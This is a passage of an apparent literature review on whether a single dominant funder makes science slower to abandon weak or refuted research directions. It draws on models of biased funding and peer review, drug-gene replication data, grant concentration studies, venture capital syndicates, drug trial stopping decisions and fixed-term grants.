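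Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials per round and five use methods that favour the drug. A newcomer has about a 25% chance of learning one of those methods. If the sponsor pays for each of those five to run 100 extra trials, the chance rises to about 44%. Their results also make up a larger share of the evidence that everyone else sees. In the simulations, more sponsorship made the community less likely to settle on the better option, although every researcher reported her results honestly and none changed her views because of the money. The sponsor had no effect if all the researchers started with the same method.

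A second funder can make this worse. Holman and Bruner add a public agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who runs 60 trials does not qualify, but she does if the sponsor funds 20 more. The agency then gives extra money to researchers the sponsor has already selected. The community does better if the agency ignores sponsored trials when it assesses applicants. A second funder therefore helps only if it does not treat the first funder's grants as evidence of merit.

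Holman and Bruner's sponsor has a fixed preference for the drug, but the mechanism does not seem to require a commercial motive. A foundation that sincerely considered one method better and funded the people who used it would change the field in the same way, if it kept that preference long enough for its grantees to train the next generation. Even if it were willing to change its mind, much of the evidence it saw would come from people it had chosen. Holman and Bruner do not simulate a funder that learns, so this extension is untested. The same mechanism could also help the field, since a funder that picked a sound method at the start would spread it faster. This is more consistent with the claim that dominant funders amplify errors than with the claim that they always delay correction.

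### When reviewers favour their own school

Evaluators can have a similar effect when they choose their successors. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, model a field with two schools of thought, one more accurate than the other. Tenured scientists decide who else receives tenure and slightly favour candidates from their own school. The power of their test is the probability that unbiased evaluators using it would reject a follower of the less accurate school. When power is low, that school may win and stay dominant, and only an increase in power can start a move towards the more accurate one.

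A simplified calculation, which is not Akerlof and Michaillat's own, shows why. Let *x* be the share of evaluators who belong to the better school, *p* the power of the test, and *h* the extra chance that an evaluator rejects someone from the other school. Candidates come from each school in proportion to its share of evaluators. A candidate from the better school passes with probability 1 − *h*(1 − *x*), and one from the false school passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *hx*). The better school grows only if its candidates pass more often, which requires *x* > (*h* − *p*) / (*h*(2 − *p*)).

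If the bias is 0.3 and the power 0.1, the better school shrinks whenever it has less than about 35% of the evaluators. If the power is greater than 0.3, the better school grows from any starting size. Whether a small school grows therefore depends on whether the test is stronger than the bias.

Akerlof and Michaillat attribute low power either to a lack of evidence or to evaluators' reluctance to use the evidence they have. Their examples include the persistence of bloodletting in the 19th century and radical mastectomy in the 20th. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, applies the argument to hierarchical organisations, where biased promotion can leave people with false beliefs in charge. A foundation could face the same problem if its managers promoted staff who shared their view of the field.

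The model concerns tenure, but grant reviewers could behave similarly. Suppose the better school makes up 20% of reviewers. If one funder puts them all on a single panel, the school will shrink. If four funders have separate panels, and the better school makes up 50% of one panel and 10% of each of the others, it can grow at the first funder. Separate panels can also preserve a false school that would have died out under a single panel, so they involve the same trade-off as stubbornness.

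A funder may also mistake agreement for independent evidence. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that as scientists come to share methods, data and collaborators, they trust each other's findings more, but their confirmations of each other's work become less informative. The argument is conceptual, but an example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a true claim always passes a replication, and a false one passes 30% of the time. Five successful replications by independent teams raise the chance that the claim is true to 99.8%. If all five teams rely on the same flawed dataset, five successes raise it only to 77%, because the teams succeed or fail together.

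A dominant funder can cause this unintentionally, for instance by asking its grantees to use common data and methods. But it cannot simply tell them to work apart. Duede and Evans point out that scientists need some shared training and methods to understand and trust each other's work. They also argue that openly shared data and code, which are meant to make results easier to check, can lead a field to settle on one approach too early.

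### What the models predict about a single funder

Only Arora and colleagues vary the number of decision-makers while keeping the total amount of research the same, and they predict that fewer, larger decision-makers will explore more widely. In the other models, the outcome depends on how funders allocate money and where the evidence comes from. Together, the models suggest that a dominant funder will be slow to drop weak directions when it considers only proposals close to its existing grants, takes advice from one school of thought, and works in a field with weak tests. A dominant funder should make much less difference where a quick, decisive test exists. Researchers could check this by comparing how long directions last after the evidence turns against them, in fields that differ in both how concentrated their funding is and how strong their tests are.

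Holman and Bruner's account makes a more specific prediction about individuals. If a funder changes a field by selection, its grantees will have held their views before their first grant, and the field will change because they become more numerous and productive. If researchers are instead adjusting their views to please the funder, their conclusions will change after they receive money. Comparing grantees' papers from before and after their first grant could distinguish these two explanations, especially alongside papers by applicants the funder rejected.

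Zollman's model predicts that when a community wrongly abandons a good research direction, the mistake will be hard to reverse, because nobody is producing new evidence about that direction. If one funder dominates, revivals should therefore be rare and usually depend on outside money or unpaid work. Histories of revived directions could show who paid for the revivals, but they would miss good directions that nobody revived.

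Lotteries allow a cleaner test of allocation rules. Avin mentions that New Zealand's Health Research Council has piloted one for some grants. When a funder chooses at random among similar applicants, the winners and losers should differ only by chance, so later differences in what they work on are probably due to the grant. Researchers can use replications to test Duede and Evans's argument in a similar way, by checking whether findings hold up more often when the new team shares the original team's methods and collaborators. Data on claimed drug-gene interactions make that comparison possible.

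## Statistical studies of concentrated communities and concentrated grants

Some statistical studies of concentration in science measure whether a few collaborating scientists write most of the papers on a claim, while others measure whether a few researchers receive most of the grant money. Most do not count funders, so they test only parts of the argument about dominant funders.

### Replication of drug-gene claims

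*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles against automated experiments. Each claim is that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. The experiments came from LINCS L1000, a US programme that measured gene activity in cells exposed to thousands of compounds. The study counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

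Since there are only two directions, about half of all claims would match by chance, and 55.6% did. Many effects changed with the type of cell, the dose or the timing, and claims about those effects did barely better than chance. Danchev and colleagues therefore focused on the 21,181 claims whose effects were consistent across conditions. Of these, 60.4% replicated. The table shows how much more often than chance these consistent claims replicated, by the amount of published support. The second column counts all claims in each group.

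| Published support | Claims | Supporting papers per claim | Replication relative to chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | About 7 | +45.5% (21.8 to 74.2) |
| High | 1,083 | About 3 | +34.5% (20.2 to 50.3) |
| Moderate | 3,743 | About 2 | +16.2% (9.8 to 22.9) |
| Low | 46,064 | Mostly 1 | +19.0% (16.9 to 21.2) |
| More findings against than for | 77 | Few | −28.9% (−61.9 to 16.7) |

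Single-paper claims replicated about 60% of the time, which is 19% more often than chance. The best-supported claims replicated about 73% of the time, which is 45% more often than chance, if chance is again about 50%. eLife's press release *Decentralising science may lead to more reliable results* mistakenly gave these percentages as the shares of claims that the experiments verified, 45% for claims with several papers and 19% for claims with one. Claims with two papers did no better than claims with one.

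Danchev and colleagues called a community centralised if a few authors had written most of the papers on a claim. Among 2,493 claims with several supporting papers and consistent effects, the odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised one would have a 52% chance. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim with a single paper.

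Claims also replicated more often when the papers supporting them had different authors, used different methods and cited different earlier work. These features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The pattern fits Duede and Evans's argument that confirmations are less informative when they come from scientists who share methods and collaborators.

The result that bears most directly on self-correction is that two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they had authors in common, and 88.9% of the time when they came from separate teams. Published disagreement was therefore about ten times as common between separate teams. If a close-knit group makes a mistake, its later papers are unlikely to reveal it. However, the study did not measure how long mistaken claims lasted.

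Close-knit groups may also discourage others from entering. Danchev and colleagues examined 295 well-supported claims and found that communities ended up more centralised when the first confirmation came from a paper that shared authors with the original (0.62 versus 0.40 on their measure). Part of this difference is automatic, because many of these claims had only about three papers and the first two count towards the measure. Their source for the idea that established groups deter outsiders is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2015), in which Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied fields after the early death of a leading scientist.

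A dominant funder would make this deterrence worse if outsiders stay away because an eminent scientist advises on grants, but the number of funders may make little difference if outsiders stay away because they do not want to challenge that scientist.

### Whether reliable results attract more laboratories

Unreliable claims may lead to centralised communities, rather than the other way around. A statistician's blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, raises the possibility that outside laboratories prefer to work on results that generalise easily. Reliable claims would then acquire decentralised communities, while fragile ones would stay with the groups that first published them.

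A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that of 100 claims, 50 are sturdy and always replicate, and 50 are fragile and replicate half the time. Outside laboratories study 60% of the sturdy claims and 20% of the fragile ones. About 88% of the 40 claims they study will replicate, compared with 67% of the other 60. Comparing the two groups would suggest that outside study made the claims more reliable, even though it had no such effect.

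The post includes replies from Evans and Danchev, who coauthored the paper. Evans thought it much more likely that laboratories fail to publish results contradicting their own earlier work than that outsiders know in advance which claims are right. Danchev argued that if claims stayed within one group because they were fragile, the group's papers should often conflict, whereas they almost always agree. But a group that repeats its own procedure may get the same fragile result each time, and it may not publish its failures. High agreement within groups is therefore compatible with both explanations.

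Some of the paper's figures support the objection. Among claims that later gained high or very high support, 72.0% of the first published studies replicated, compared with 60.1% for claims that only ever had one paper. Sturdier claims therefore did attract more work, though this does not show that the extra work came from outsiders. Danchev and colleagues also adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which should remove some of the difference between sturdy and fragile claims. Danchev accepted that the findings show only an association.

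In *Detecting signal from science*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020) extended the work to claims about how one gene affects another. They used two programs to extract these claims from biomedical abstracts and again compared them with LINCS L1000. One program was about 95% accurate and the other about 25%, but the less accurate one collected far more claims.

For interactions with a clear effect, a model by Belikov and colleagues predicted fairly well which published claims had the direction of the effect right. Given one correct and one incorrect claim, it ranked the correct one higher 77% of the time in the first set of claims and 74% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Claims were more often correct when several communities had studied them, and less often correct when one community dominated or the papers shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal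 or institution did not help predict which claims were correct.

The best predictor was the size of the surrounding cluster of related claims. Belikov and colleagues conclude that having many scientists study the same problem helps, provided they work independently. The follow-up shares two authors with the earlier paper and uses the same experiments as its standard, so it is not a fully independent check. It is also observational, so the selection objection applies to it too.

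Neither study recorded who paid for the research. Belikov and colleagues suggest that an agency such as the US National Institutes of Health could increase the number of communities on a topic by favouring independent investigators. A dominant funder would cause the problem these studies describe only if it supported a close-knit group, for instance by choosing new grantees on the advice of existing ones.

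### Large grants and diminishing returns

Research on grants is mostly about whether funders should give large sums to a few researchers or smaller sums to many. Of the 92 papers that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed, 24 compared the amount of funding with research performance. Most of these showed that returns stop growing, or grow more slowly, once grants pass a certain size, which varied between fields and countries. More than half of the 92 papers were about the United States or Canada, nearly half covered medical research, and 28 were opinion pieces or similar short contributions.

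Studies that found diminishing returns to research funding include one of researchers in Québec by Mongeon and colleagues (2016). *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021) reports from this and an earlier Québec study that 11% to 18% of researchers, depending on the discipline, led the projects behind about 80% of external grants. Diminishing returns favour smaller grants. For example, if a researcher's output grows with the square root of her funding, someone with 4 units of money produces twice as much as someone with 1 unit, but four people with 1 unit each together produce four times as much.

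Aagaard and colleagues also list arguments for larger grants, which can pay for expensive equipment, lower administrative costs and give researchers the stable funding that frees them to attempt risky work. Hicks and Katz, whom they describe as the clearest supporters of concentration, argue that productivity varies more among scientists than funding does, so a system based on merit would distribute funding more unequally than the present one.

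These studies provide little evidence about how quickly funders abandon weak directions, because they mostly measure papers and citations, and a weak direction can produce plenty of both. Madsen points out that scientists also cite work to criticise it.

### Several funders with similar priorities

Madsen's dissertation is more relevant to dominant funders because it compares what different funders pay for. It covers seven UK research councils and fifteen public and private Danish funders. One of its papers combines the two countries and reports about 65,000 grants, although its sample table lists only 59,820 (41,416 British and 18,404 Danish).

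Madsen classified each grant by the papers its holder published. An algorithm grouped papers into 864 broad topics and 3,999 narrow ones, based on which papers cited each other. If two-thirds of the papers from a grant were on one topic, he assigned two-thirds of its money to that topic.

In a related analysis of 30,622 British grants from 2005 to 2017, a quarter of the topics received 70% of the funding. Topics also tended to keep their rank. Those that started in the best-funded quarter had a median rank at the 71st percentile a year later and around the 73rd in the following four years. Those that started in the bottom quarter stayed around the 15th percentile.

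A topic's funding in each of the previous four years helped predict its current funding, but its funding five years earlier added little. Madsen suggests that topics go through fairly short cycles of popularity. Funding was less stable in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences, even though the UK's social science council gave 82% of its money to a quarter of its topics. A funder that concentrates its money on a few topics may therefore still change which topics it favours.

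Madsen's data do not show which topics deserved their funding, so it is hard to tell from them whether weak topics were abandoned slowly. A topic may keep its funding for five years because it keeps producing good results. To count continued funding as a failure, one would need evidence that the topic had become weak during that time.

Madsen also asked whether concentration among researchers narrows the range of topics. In Denmark, the best-funded fifth of 7,539 grant holders received 75% of the money. In one comparison, 80% of the best-funded researchers worked on the best-funded topics, compared with 20% to 30% of the least-funded. Some of this overlap is automatic, because a researcher's own large grants increase the total for her topic. But Madsen argues that if all researchers were choosing the most important topics, those with small grants would be working on them too.

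Funders can also steer research by reserving money for chosen themes. Madsen and a colleague studied 10,475 scientists with grants from two UK councils. They matched winners of themed grants with similar winners of open grants, and compared each person's papers from before, during and after the grant. While the grant lasted, winners of themed grants moved further from their earlier topics than winners of open grants did. Afterwards, the other work of both groups was equally close to their earlier topics.

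These scientists could return to their old topics only if someone would fund that work. In a field with a dominant funder, such funding may not exist, so a theme could have a more lasting effect there. The study does not test this, and the difficulty of changing topic may also keep researchers on their current ones.

Having more funders may not spread money across more topics, because different funders can favor the same ones. Madsen ranked disciplines and topics in Denmark by how much public funding they received, and again by private funding. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.77 for disciplines, 0.67 for broad topics and 0.53 for narrow ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Themed and open grants overlapped to a similar degree in both countries.

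In disease research, both kinds of funder favoured some conditions and neglected others. Diabetes received 11% of disease-related funding and breast cancer 7%, although each accounted for a far smaller share of the country's burden of illness. Back and neck pain accounted for about 9% of that burden but received just under 1% of the funding. Madsen does not argue that funding should match the burden of illness exactly, since some conditions offer better opportunities for discovery.

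He concludes that having a variety of funders may not make research more varied. Many funders use similar standards of excellence and know little about each other's decisions, so their individually reasonable choices can concentrate funding on the same people and topics. Denmark may be unusual because several of its private foundations own large companies in fields such as pharmaceuticals.

Overlap of this kind weakens the protection that several funders offer against large errors. The earlier calculation of how concentration magnifies errors assumed that funders' mistakes are independent. If any two funders' mistakes have a correlation of *r*, *H* + (1 − *H*)*r* replaces the concentration index, *H*. For fifteen equal funders, *H* is about 0.07. The new figure is 0.53 if *r* is 0.5, the same as for about 1.9 equal, independent funders, and 0.16 if *r* is 0.1, the same as for about six.

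Madsen's correlations cannot simply replace *r* in this formula. They describe how funders rank topics, and funders may agree because they share mistakes or because they have all recognised the same good opportunities. Still, a count of Danish funders would overstate how many independent judgements shape the country's research.

Madsen had data only on awarded grants. He tried for two years to obtain data on rejected applications but failed, so he cannot tell whether a topic received little money because funders turned it down or because few researchers applied. His classification also misses grants that led to no papers in the database he used, so it may leave out some failed projects.

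### A direct test

None of these studies relates a funder's share of a field to the time the field takes to drop a refuted claim. A study that did would start with claims that strong evidence, such as a large trial or a careful replication, had contradicted at a known date. For each claim, researchers would work out each funder's share from the acknowledgements in papers published before the refutation. Later papers would distort the shares, because if one funder leaves promptly after the refutation, the remaining ones will look more dominant.

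The study would measure how long it took for new work that relied on the refuted claim to fall to, say, half its previous level. It would count only papers that relied on the claim, since critics also write about refuted claims. Claims that were still active when the study ended would have to stay in the sample, because leaving them out would hide the slowest cases. Researchers would also need to compare refutations of similar strength in fields with similar costs, since expensive fields may both attract fewer funders and change more slowly.

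A study would need a large sample. Suppose that claims last an average of seven years after refutation under a dominant funder and five years elsewhere, with a constant chance of abandonment each year. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 280 abandoned claims, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Danchev and colleagues' data contain only 77 claims with clearly more findings against them than for them, so a study would have to draw on several fields. It would need still more claims if many shared the same funder, because one funder's decisions are not independent of each other.

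The same data could help separate the delay, speed and amplification claims, since they would show both the average time to abandonment and how much it varies. To check for false stops, researchers would also have to follow claims that a field abandoned after a mistaken refutation, and record whether anyone later revived them and who funded the work.

Fields with a dominant funder may be unusually difficult, so better evidence would come from cases where a funder's share of a field's funding changed for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a fall in the value of its endowment or a donor's death. Researchers could then compare how quickly the field dropped refuted claims before and after the change.

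## Records of when funders stop projects

Venture capital and drug development leave better records of stopping decisions than research grants do, because someone has to decide at each stage whether to pay for the next. Databases record who paid again, who dropped out and how the project turned out. Venture investors and drug companies seek profit, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to a research funder's. But if even they stop failing projects late, wanting to avoid waste is not enough to make funders stop on time.

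### Venture investors who keep paying

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, mostly with money from institutions such as pension funds and endowments, known as limited partners. They usually invest in rounds. *Coordination Frictions in Venture Capital Syndicates* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes each round as an experiment in which the investor puts in a small amount and decides whether to put in more after seeing the results. Venture firms typically write off more than half of their investments, so much of their work is deciding when to give up.

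Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined US venture investments from 1989 to 2004. Investors became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they took part in, although expected returns fell from round to round. Together, these trends suggest that investors stay too long. Fewer terminations alone would be weak evidence, because if investors drop the worst companies early, the survivors should be better and fewer of them should need to be dropped.

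Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance in the venture capital industry*, tests whether investors stop funding companies at the right times. If they did, the pattern of their decisions over successive rounds should mirror the pattern of their companies' success. In data from 1989 to 2001, the two patterns differed systematically.

A particular decision to fund a later round can be right even when returns fall from round to round. Later rounds usually cost more and carry less risk, so a lower expected return may be reasonable. The firm may also have nothing better to fund.

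Guler also interviewed venture investors and managers of the companies they funded. Individual biases, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, explained only part of the pattern. The interviews also pointed to pressure from co-investors, relations among the partners within a firm, and the limited life of a venture fund. Partners who need each other's votes may hesitate to oppose a colleague's favourite company, and a fund near the end of its life may have no time to start again with a new company. Guler concluded that safeguards against individual bias can introduce political pressures. She found that pressure from co-investors and limited partners may influence decisions regardless of expected returns, but she did not show that a company with four investors survives longer than the same company with one.

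Startups that raise more rounds also tend to have more investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that the average US startup in their data had three investors, and that startups that reached a third round had nearly four. A venture firm in a late round therefore has more money already in the company, a longer relationship with its founders and more co-investors to disappoint. Any of these could make it slower to leave.

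### What it costs to leave a syndicate

Investors who fund a company together form a syndicate. *After the Break-Up* (Zhelyazkov and Gulati, 2016) studies what happened to US venture firms that left syndicates between 1985 and 2008. It counts a firm as having left if it permanently disappeared from a company's list of investors.

Withdrawal damaged the firm's later opportunities in three ways. The co-investors it had left behind became less likely to work with it again. Venture firms in general also became less willing to partner with firms that had a high proportion of withdrawals. Firms that had worked with the abandoned co-investors were more reluctant than others, apparently because they had heard complaints that were not public, though these complaints added little when the public record was already bad.

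HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Zhelyazkov worked, suggests in a summary of the study that investors who stay in poor deals may be making a calculated trade-off. Suppose a firm must decide whether to put another 1 unit into a company that will probably return 0.8. Leaving would save 0.2. But if the firm would also lose five future invitations from its partners, each worth 0.05, it would lose 0.25 by leaving, which is more than it would save. A firm with no partners would have no such invitations to lose, so it would stop.

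Several funders can therefore delay an exit that one funder would have made. In the earlier arithmetic, a weak direction survived because either of two funders could continue it alone. Here, both funders may privately want to stop, but neither wants to be seen leaving first. Zhelyazkov and Gulati measured the penalty for leaving, which could exist without changing many decisions. Showing that it delays exits would require comparing similar failing companies whose investors had different amounts to lose by leaving.

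The penalty seems to extend to relations with the companies themselves. Cabral, Kumar and Park (2024) found that startups and traditional venture firms tend to avoid corporate investors with a record of weak commitment. Refinancing models suggest that a patron gains from a reputation for stopping projects because it discourages people with poor ones, but the study's findings suggest that it can also drive away people with good ones. A dominant research funder risks less from such a reputation, since applicants have few other places to go and it has few co-funders to offend. Stopping a project should therefore harm a dominant funder less than it harms a member of a syndicate, which supports the claim that dominance speeds up abandonment.

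Having several investors can also cause false stops. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that a new investor knows less about a company than the existing ones, so it watches whether they invest again. If one of them declines, the newcomer may assume the company is in trouble. The existing investor may have declined only because its priorities changed, as corporate investors' often do, but an outsider cannot easily tell. A sound company may then fail because nobody will replace the missing money.

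Research funders could misread each other in the same way. When a large foundation leaves a field, smaller ones may infer that its staff saw something discouraging, and this effect should be strongest when the departing funder knew the field best. A second funder is then a poor safeguard against wrongly stopping a project, because it bases its opinion on the first funder's decision.

Some investors avoid the problem with a fixed rule. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a seed investor, Founders Collective, that invests only in a company's earliest round. Because it never joins the next round, other investors can't infer anything about a company from its absence. If it reinvested in only its favourites, other investors would see the rest as failures.

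### Drug companies with one product and with many

In drug development, one company often decides alone whether to stop a project, so the number of funders matters less and it is easier to see what the company stands to lose. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it on much larger groups, sometimes thousands of patients. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites an earlier sample of 68 drugs in which the phases cost an average of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million, so stopping after Phase I saves most of the money.

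Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had many drugs, with early-stage companies, which typically had none on the market and only one or two in trials. They classified companies by revenue rather than by number of products, treating any company with annual revenue below $30 million as early-stage.

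Their argument starts from the rule that a company should continue to Phase II when *pX* − *I* is at least *A*, where *p* is the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* the value of a success, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. But if a one-drug company drops its drug, its managers may lose their jobs or the value of their specialised knowledge. If *b* is the benefit the managers get from continuing, they will continue when *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

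With invented values of 120 for *X*, 23.5 for *I* and 0.5 for *A*, the company should continue if Phase II has at least a 20% chance of success. If *b* is 6, the managers will continue even if the chance is only 15%. Project managers in large companies have similar interests, but the executives above them choose among many drugs and have no special reason to favour any one.

The data fit this argument, and the pattern was strongest among early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash.

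| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |
| Phase III entries as a share of Phase I drugs | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

The drugs that early-stage companies took into Phase II also performed worse. On average, tumours shrank in 6.1% of patients in early-stage companies' trials, compared with 12.0% in mature companies' trials. Among drugs that entered Phase II within two years, US regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

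Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether larger potential payoffs justified the early-stage companies' worse odds. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and adjusting for novelty and market size barely changed the gap in Phase II entry. The early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market averaged $108 million in sales in the third year after launch, compared with $204 million for mature companies' drugs. However, only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs had reached the market, and a large company's sales force may explain much of the difference.

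A lower bar after Phase I can explain only part of the results in the table. Early-stage companies took 8.3% of their Phase I drugs to Phase III, about half the share for mature companies. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and used the same standard for Phase III, the early-stage companies should have had at least as large a share reach Phase III, because they let more of their drugs into Phase II. So they must also have started with worse drugs or applied a stricter standard later. Lack of money for Phase III is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the companies with more cash reached it least often. The excess of weak drugs in Phase II therefore came partly from the drugs these companies chose to start.

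The data also cannot show why managers continued. Guedj and Scharfstein note that *b* can also represent excessive optimism. A founder who has spent ten years on one molecule may sincerely overrate it and so make the same decision as one protecting a salary.

The results for cash are more relevant to patrons. Early-stage companies with little cash had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial, and their decisions looked much like those of mature companies. Companies with plenty of cash could continue without asking anyone. The earlier models also suggested that uncommitted money makes a funder slow to stop, whatever its share of the field. However, the companies' cash was not randomly assigned. Some may have raised it when share prices were high and investors were uncritical, in which case a drug that attracted money could have been poor from the start.

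A dominant research funder resembles the mature company if its leaders compare many directions and can move money between them. A programme officer with a separate budget for a single direction is more like the manager of a one-drug company. Researchers whose whole career depends on one method are in that position too, and they usually know more about the method's prospects than the funder does.

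### Whether an alliance partner helps

Many early-stage drug companies develop drugs in alliances with large pharmaceutical companies, which pay for trials in return for the right to sell the drug. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5% of the early-stage companies' drugs had some kind of alliance when Phase I began. These drugs entered Phase II about as often as drugs without an alliance. They should have entered it less often if a second payer made companies more willing to drop weak drugs.

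Guedj and Scharfstein also cite a related study by Guedj, in which mature companies were more likely to take a drug from Phase I to Phase II when developing it with an early-stage partner than when developing it alone. Huang and Xu's model predicts the opposite for partners who struggle to agree on a rescue. The model may not apply, because a company that pays for a trial under a contract need not share control of the decision. Large companies may also form alliances around the more promising drugs, which would hide any disciplining effect.

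Guo and colleagues, who developed Huang and Xu's argument further, tested how alliances in the drug industry relate to new drugs. This is indirect evidence about stopping, because new drugs come from successful projects. Alliances could produce more new drugs by dropping failures sooner and freeing the money, by starting with better ideas, or by combining different skills. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when unsuccessful projects ended and what the partners knew at the time.

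### Milestones in public research

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds early work on energy technology, gives its programme directors unusual freedom to stage payments as venture investors do. The directors agree on milestones with each team and follow its progress during the grant. Goldstein and Kearney's study of the agency's project management described how directors shortened, extended or ended projects in response to that progress. Someone other than the person running the project therefore decides, during the grant, whether to stop it.

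The directors also have a large say in which projects to start. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with what traditional peer review would have selected. Directors tended to favour proposals on which the expert reviewers disagreed, and apparently also those that reviewers called creative. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss of short-term performance. (Kearney works for an investment firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

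A funder that can stop projects early can take more risks at the start. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how informative the milestones are. Suppose a funder has 30 units of money, each project costs 1 unit in the first year and 2 more to finish, and 30% of projects are good. The table compares funding every project to the end with using one of three kinds of milestone to decide which projects to stop after the first year.

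| Milestone | Good projects that pass | Weak projects that pass | Projects started | Good projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Uninformative | 80% | 80% | 11.5 | 2.8 |

The informative milestone ends a fifth of the good projects, but the funder still finishes more good projects than it would with no milestone, because it spends less on weak ones and can start more projects. Using the uninformative milestone is worse than using none. A funder working on a problem with no early signs of success could therefore do harm by insisting on annual targets, and its researchers would have a reason to propose projects whose targets are easy to meet.

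ARPA-E has a single payer and a strong stopping rule, so the two can coexist. But its record is also limited as evidence about dominant funders. Companies and other government programmes fund energy technology too, so a team that ARPA-E drops may find support elsewhere. A funder whose refusal would end a whole line of work may find the same rule much harder to apply.

### Fixed end dates and outside review

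Work under an open-ended grant continues until someone ends it, and that person has to justify the decision. If the grant has a fixed term, someone has to make the case for continuing the work or it ends.

The US National Science Foundation funds its Science and Technology Centers for fixed terms. A centre receives an initial award of up to five years and may win one renewal of similar length after a review that includes outside experts. The Foundation then expects it to find other support or close. Janelia, a research campus that depends on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as its single funder, has gone further by choosing whole research areas for terms of about 15 years. Its example shows that a sole funder can commit in advance to leaving a subject.

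Publishing an end date directly addresses the soft budget constraint, because it makes an extension embarrassing. It also gives researchers time to prepare, and it removes the stigma that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, because outsiders can infer little about a centre's quality from a scheduled closure.

A shorter term limits how long a weak direction can continue. If a direction turns weak at a random point in a 15-year term and nobody intervenes, it will run for another 7.5 years on average, compared with 2.5 years under a five-year term. But a fixed term ends good and weak directions alike, and five years may be too short for work that depends on building an instrument or following patients.

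Renewal reviews can reduce those false stops by making exceptions for the best work. But they can also make the end date a formality if the reviewers share the researchers' school of thought or funder. Outside reviewers are most useful when they would lose nothing if the centre closed. In a field with one dominant funder, they may have to come from neighbouring fields, where they will be more independent but may understand the work less well.

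Unlike an end date on a project, an end date on the funder's own money can make it harder to stop weak work. Guler's interviews suggested that the limited life of venture funds adds to the pressure to keep investing in companies they already back. A foundation that plans to spend all its money by a certain year could face the same pressure. In its last few years, a new direction would have little time to produce anything, so a disappointing old one might still be the best use of the remaining money.

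### What it costs researchers to move

A funder can stop paying for a research direction in a day, but the researchers in it take much longer to become useful elsewhere. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He measured how far scientists were willing to move from their earlier work to apply for US National Institutes of Health grants on particular topics. Even a small change of topic required substantial extra funding. He also found signs that these grant competitions attracted more productive scientists, which might offset the extra cost.

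Scientists who change research direction tend to produce less influential work at first. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades and appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements.

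Researchers may change topic because their careers are already going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined unexpected events that pushed or drew people into new topics, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. They measured impact mostly by citations, which may undervalue a newcomer whose work other specialists are slow to notice.

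Researchers can lose productivity when they change direction, so some stops that look late are reasonable. Suppose ten researchers each produce work worth 1.0 a year in an old direction, while specialists in a new direction each produce 1.3. If the ten would be 30% less productive than the specialists after moving, they would each produce only 0.91. Moving them would reduce output in the short run, although giving the same money to ten specialists would increase it. If there are few trained specialists to hire, as in a young field, the funder may have good reason to wait.

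Dependence on a single funder shifts these costs onto researchers. In a field with several funders, a researcher who does not want to change topic can look for money elsewhere. The field loses some money to an old direction but keeps the researcher's skills. When the only funder leaves, the researcher must accept the penalty for changing topic or leave the field, which gives researchers a stronger reason to defend a direction they privately doubt. A funder can weaken that reason by paying for the move, for instance with a year or two of salary that does not depend on immediate results in the new topic. Myers's findings suggest that this would be expensive, but the sum could still be small compared with the cost of funding a weak programme for another five years.

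### Does the number of funders or the stopping rule matter more?

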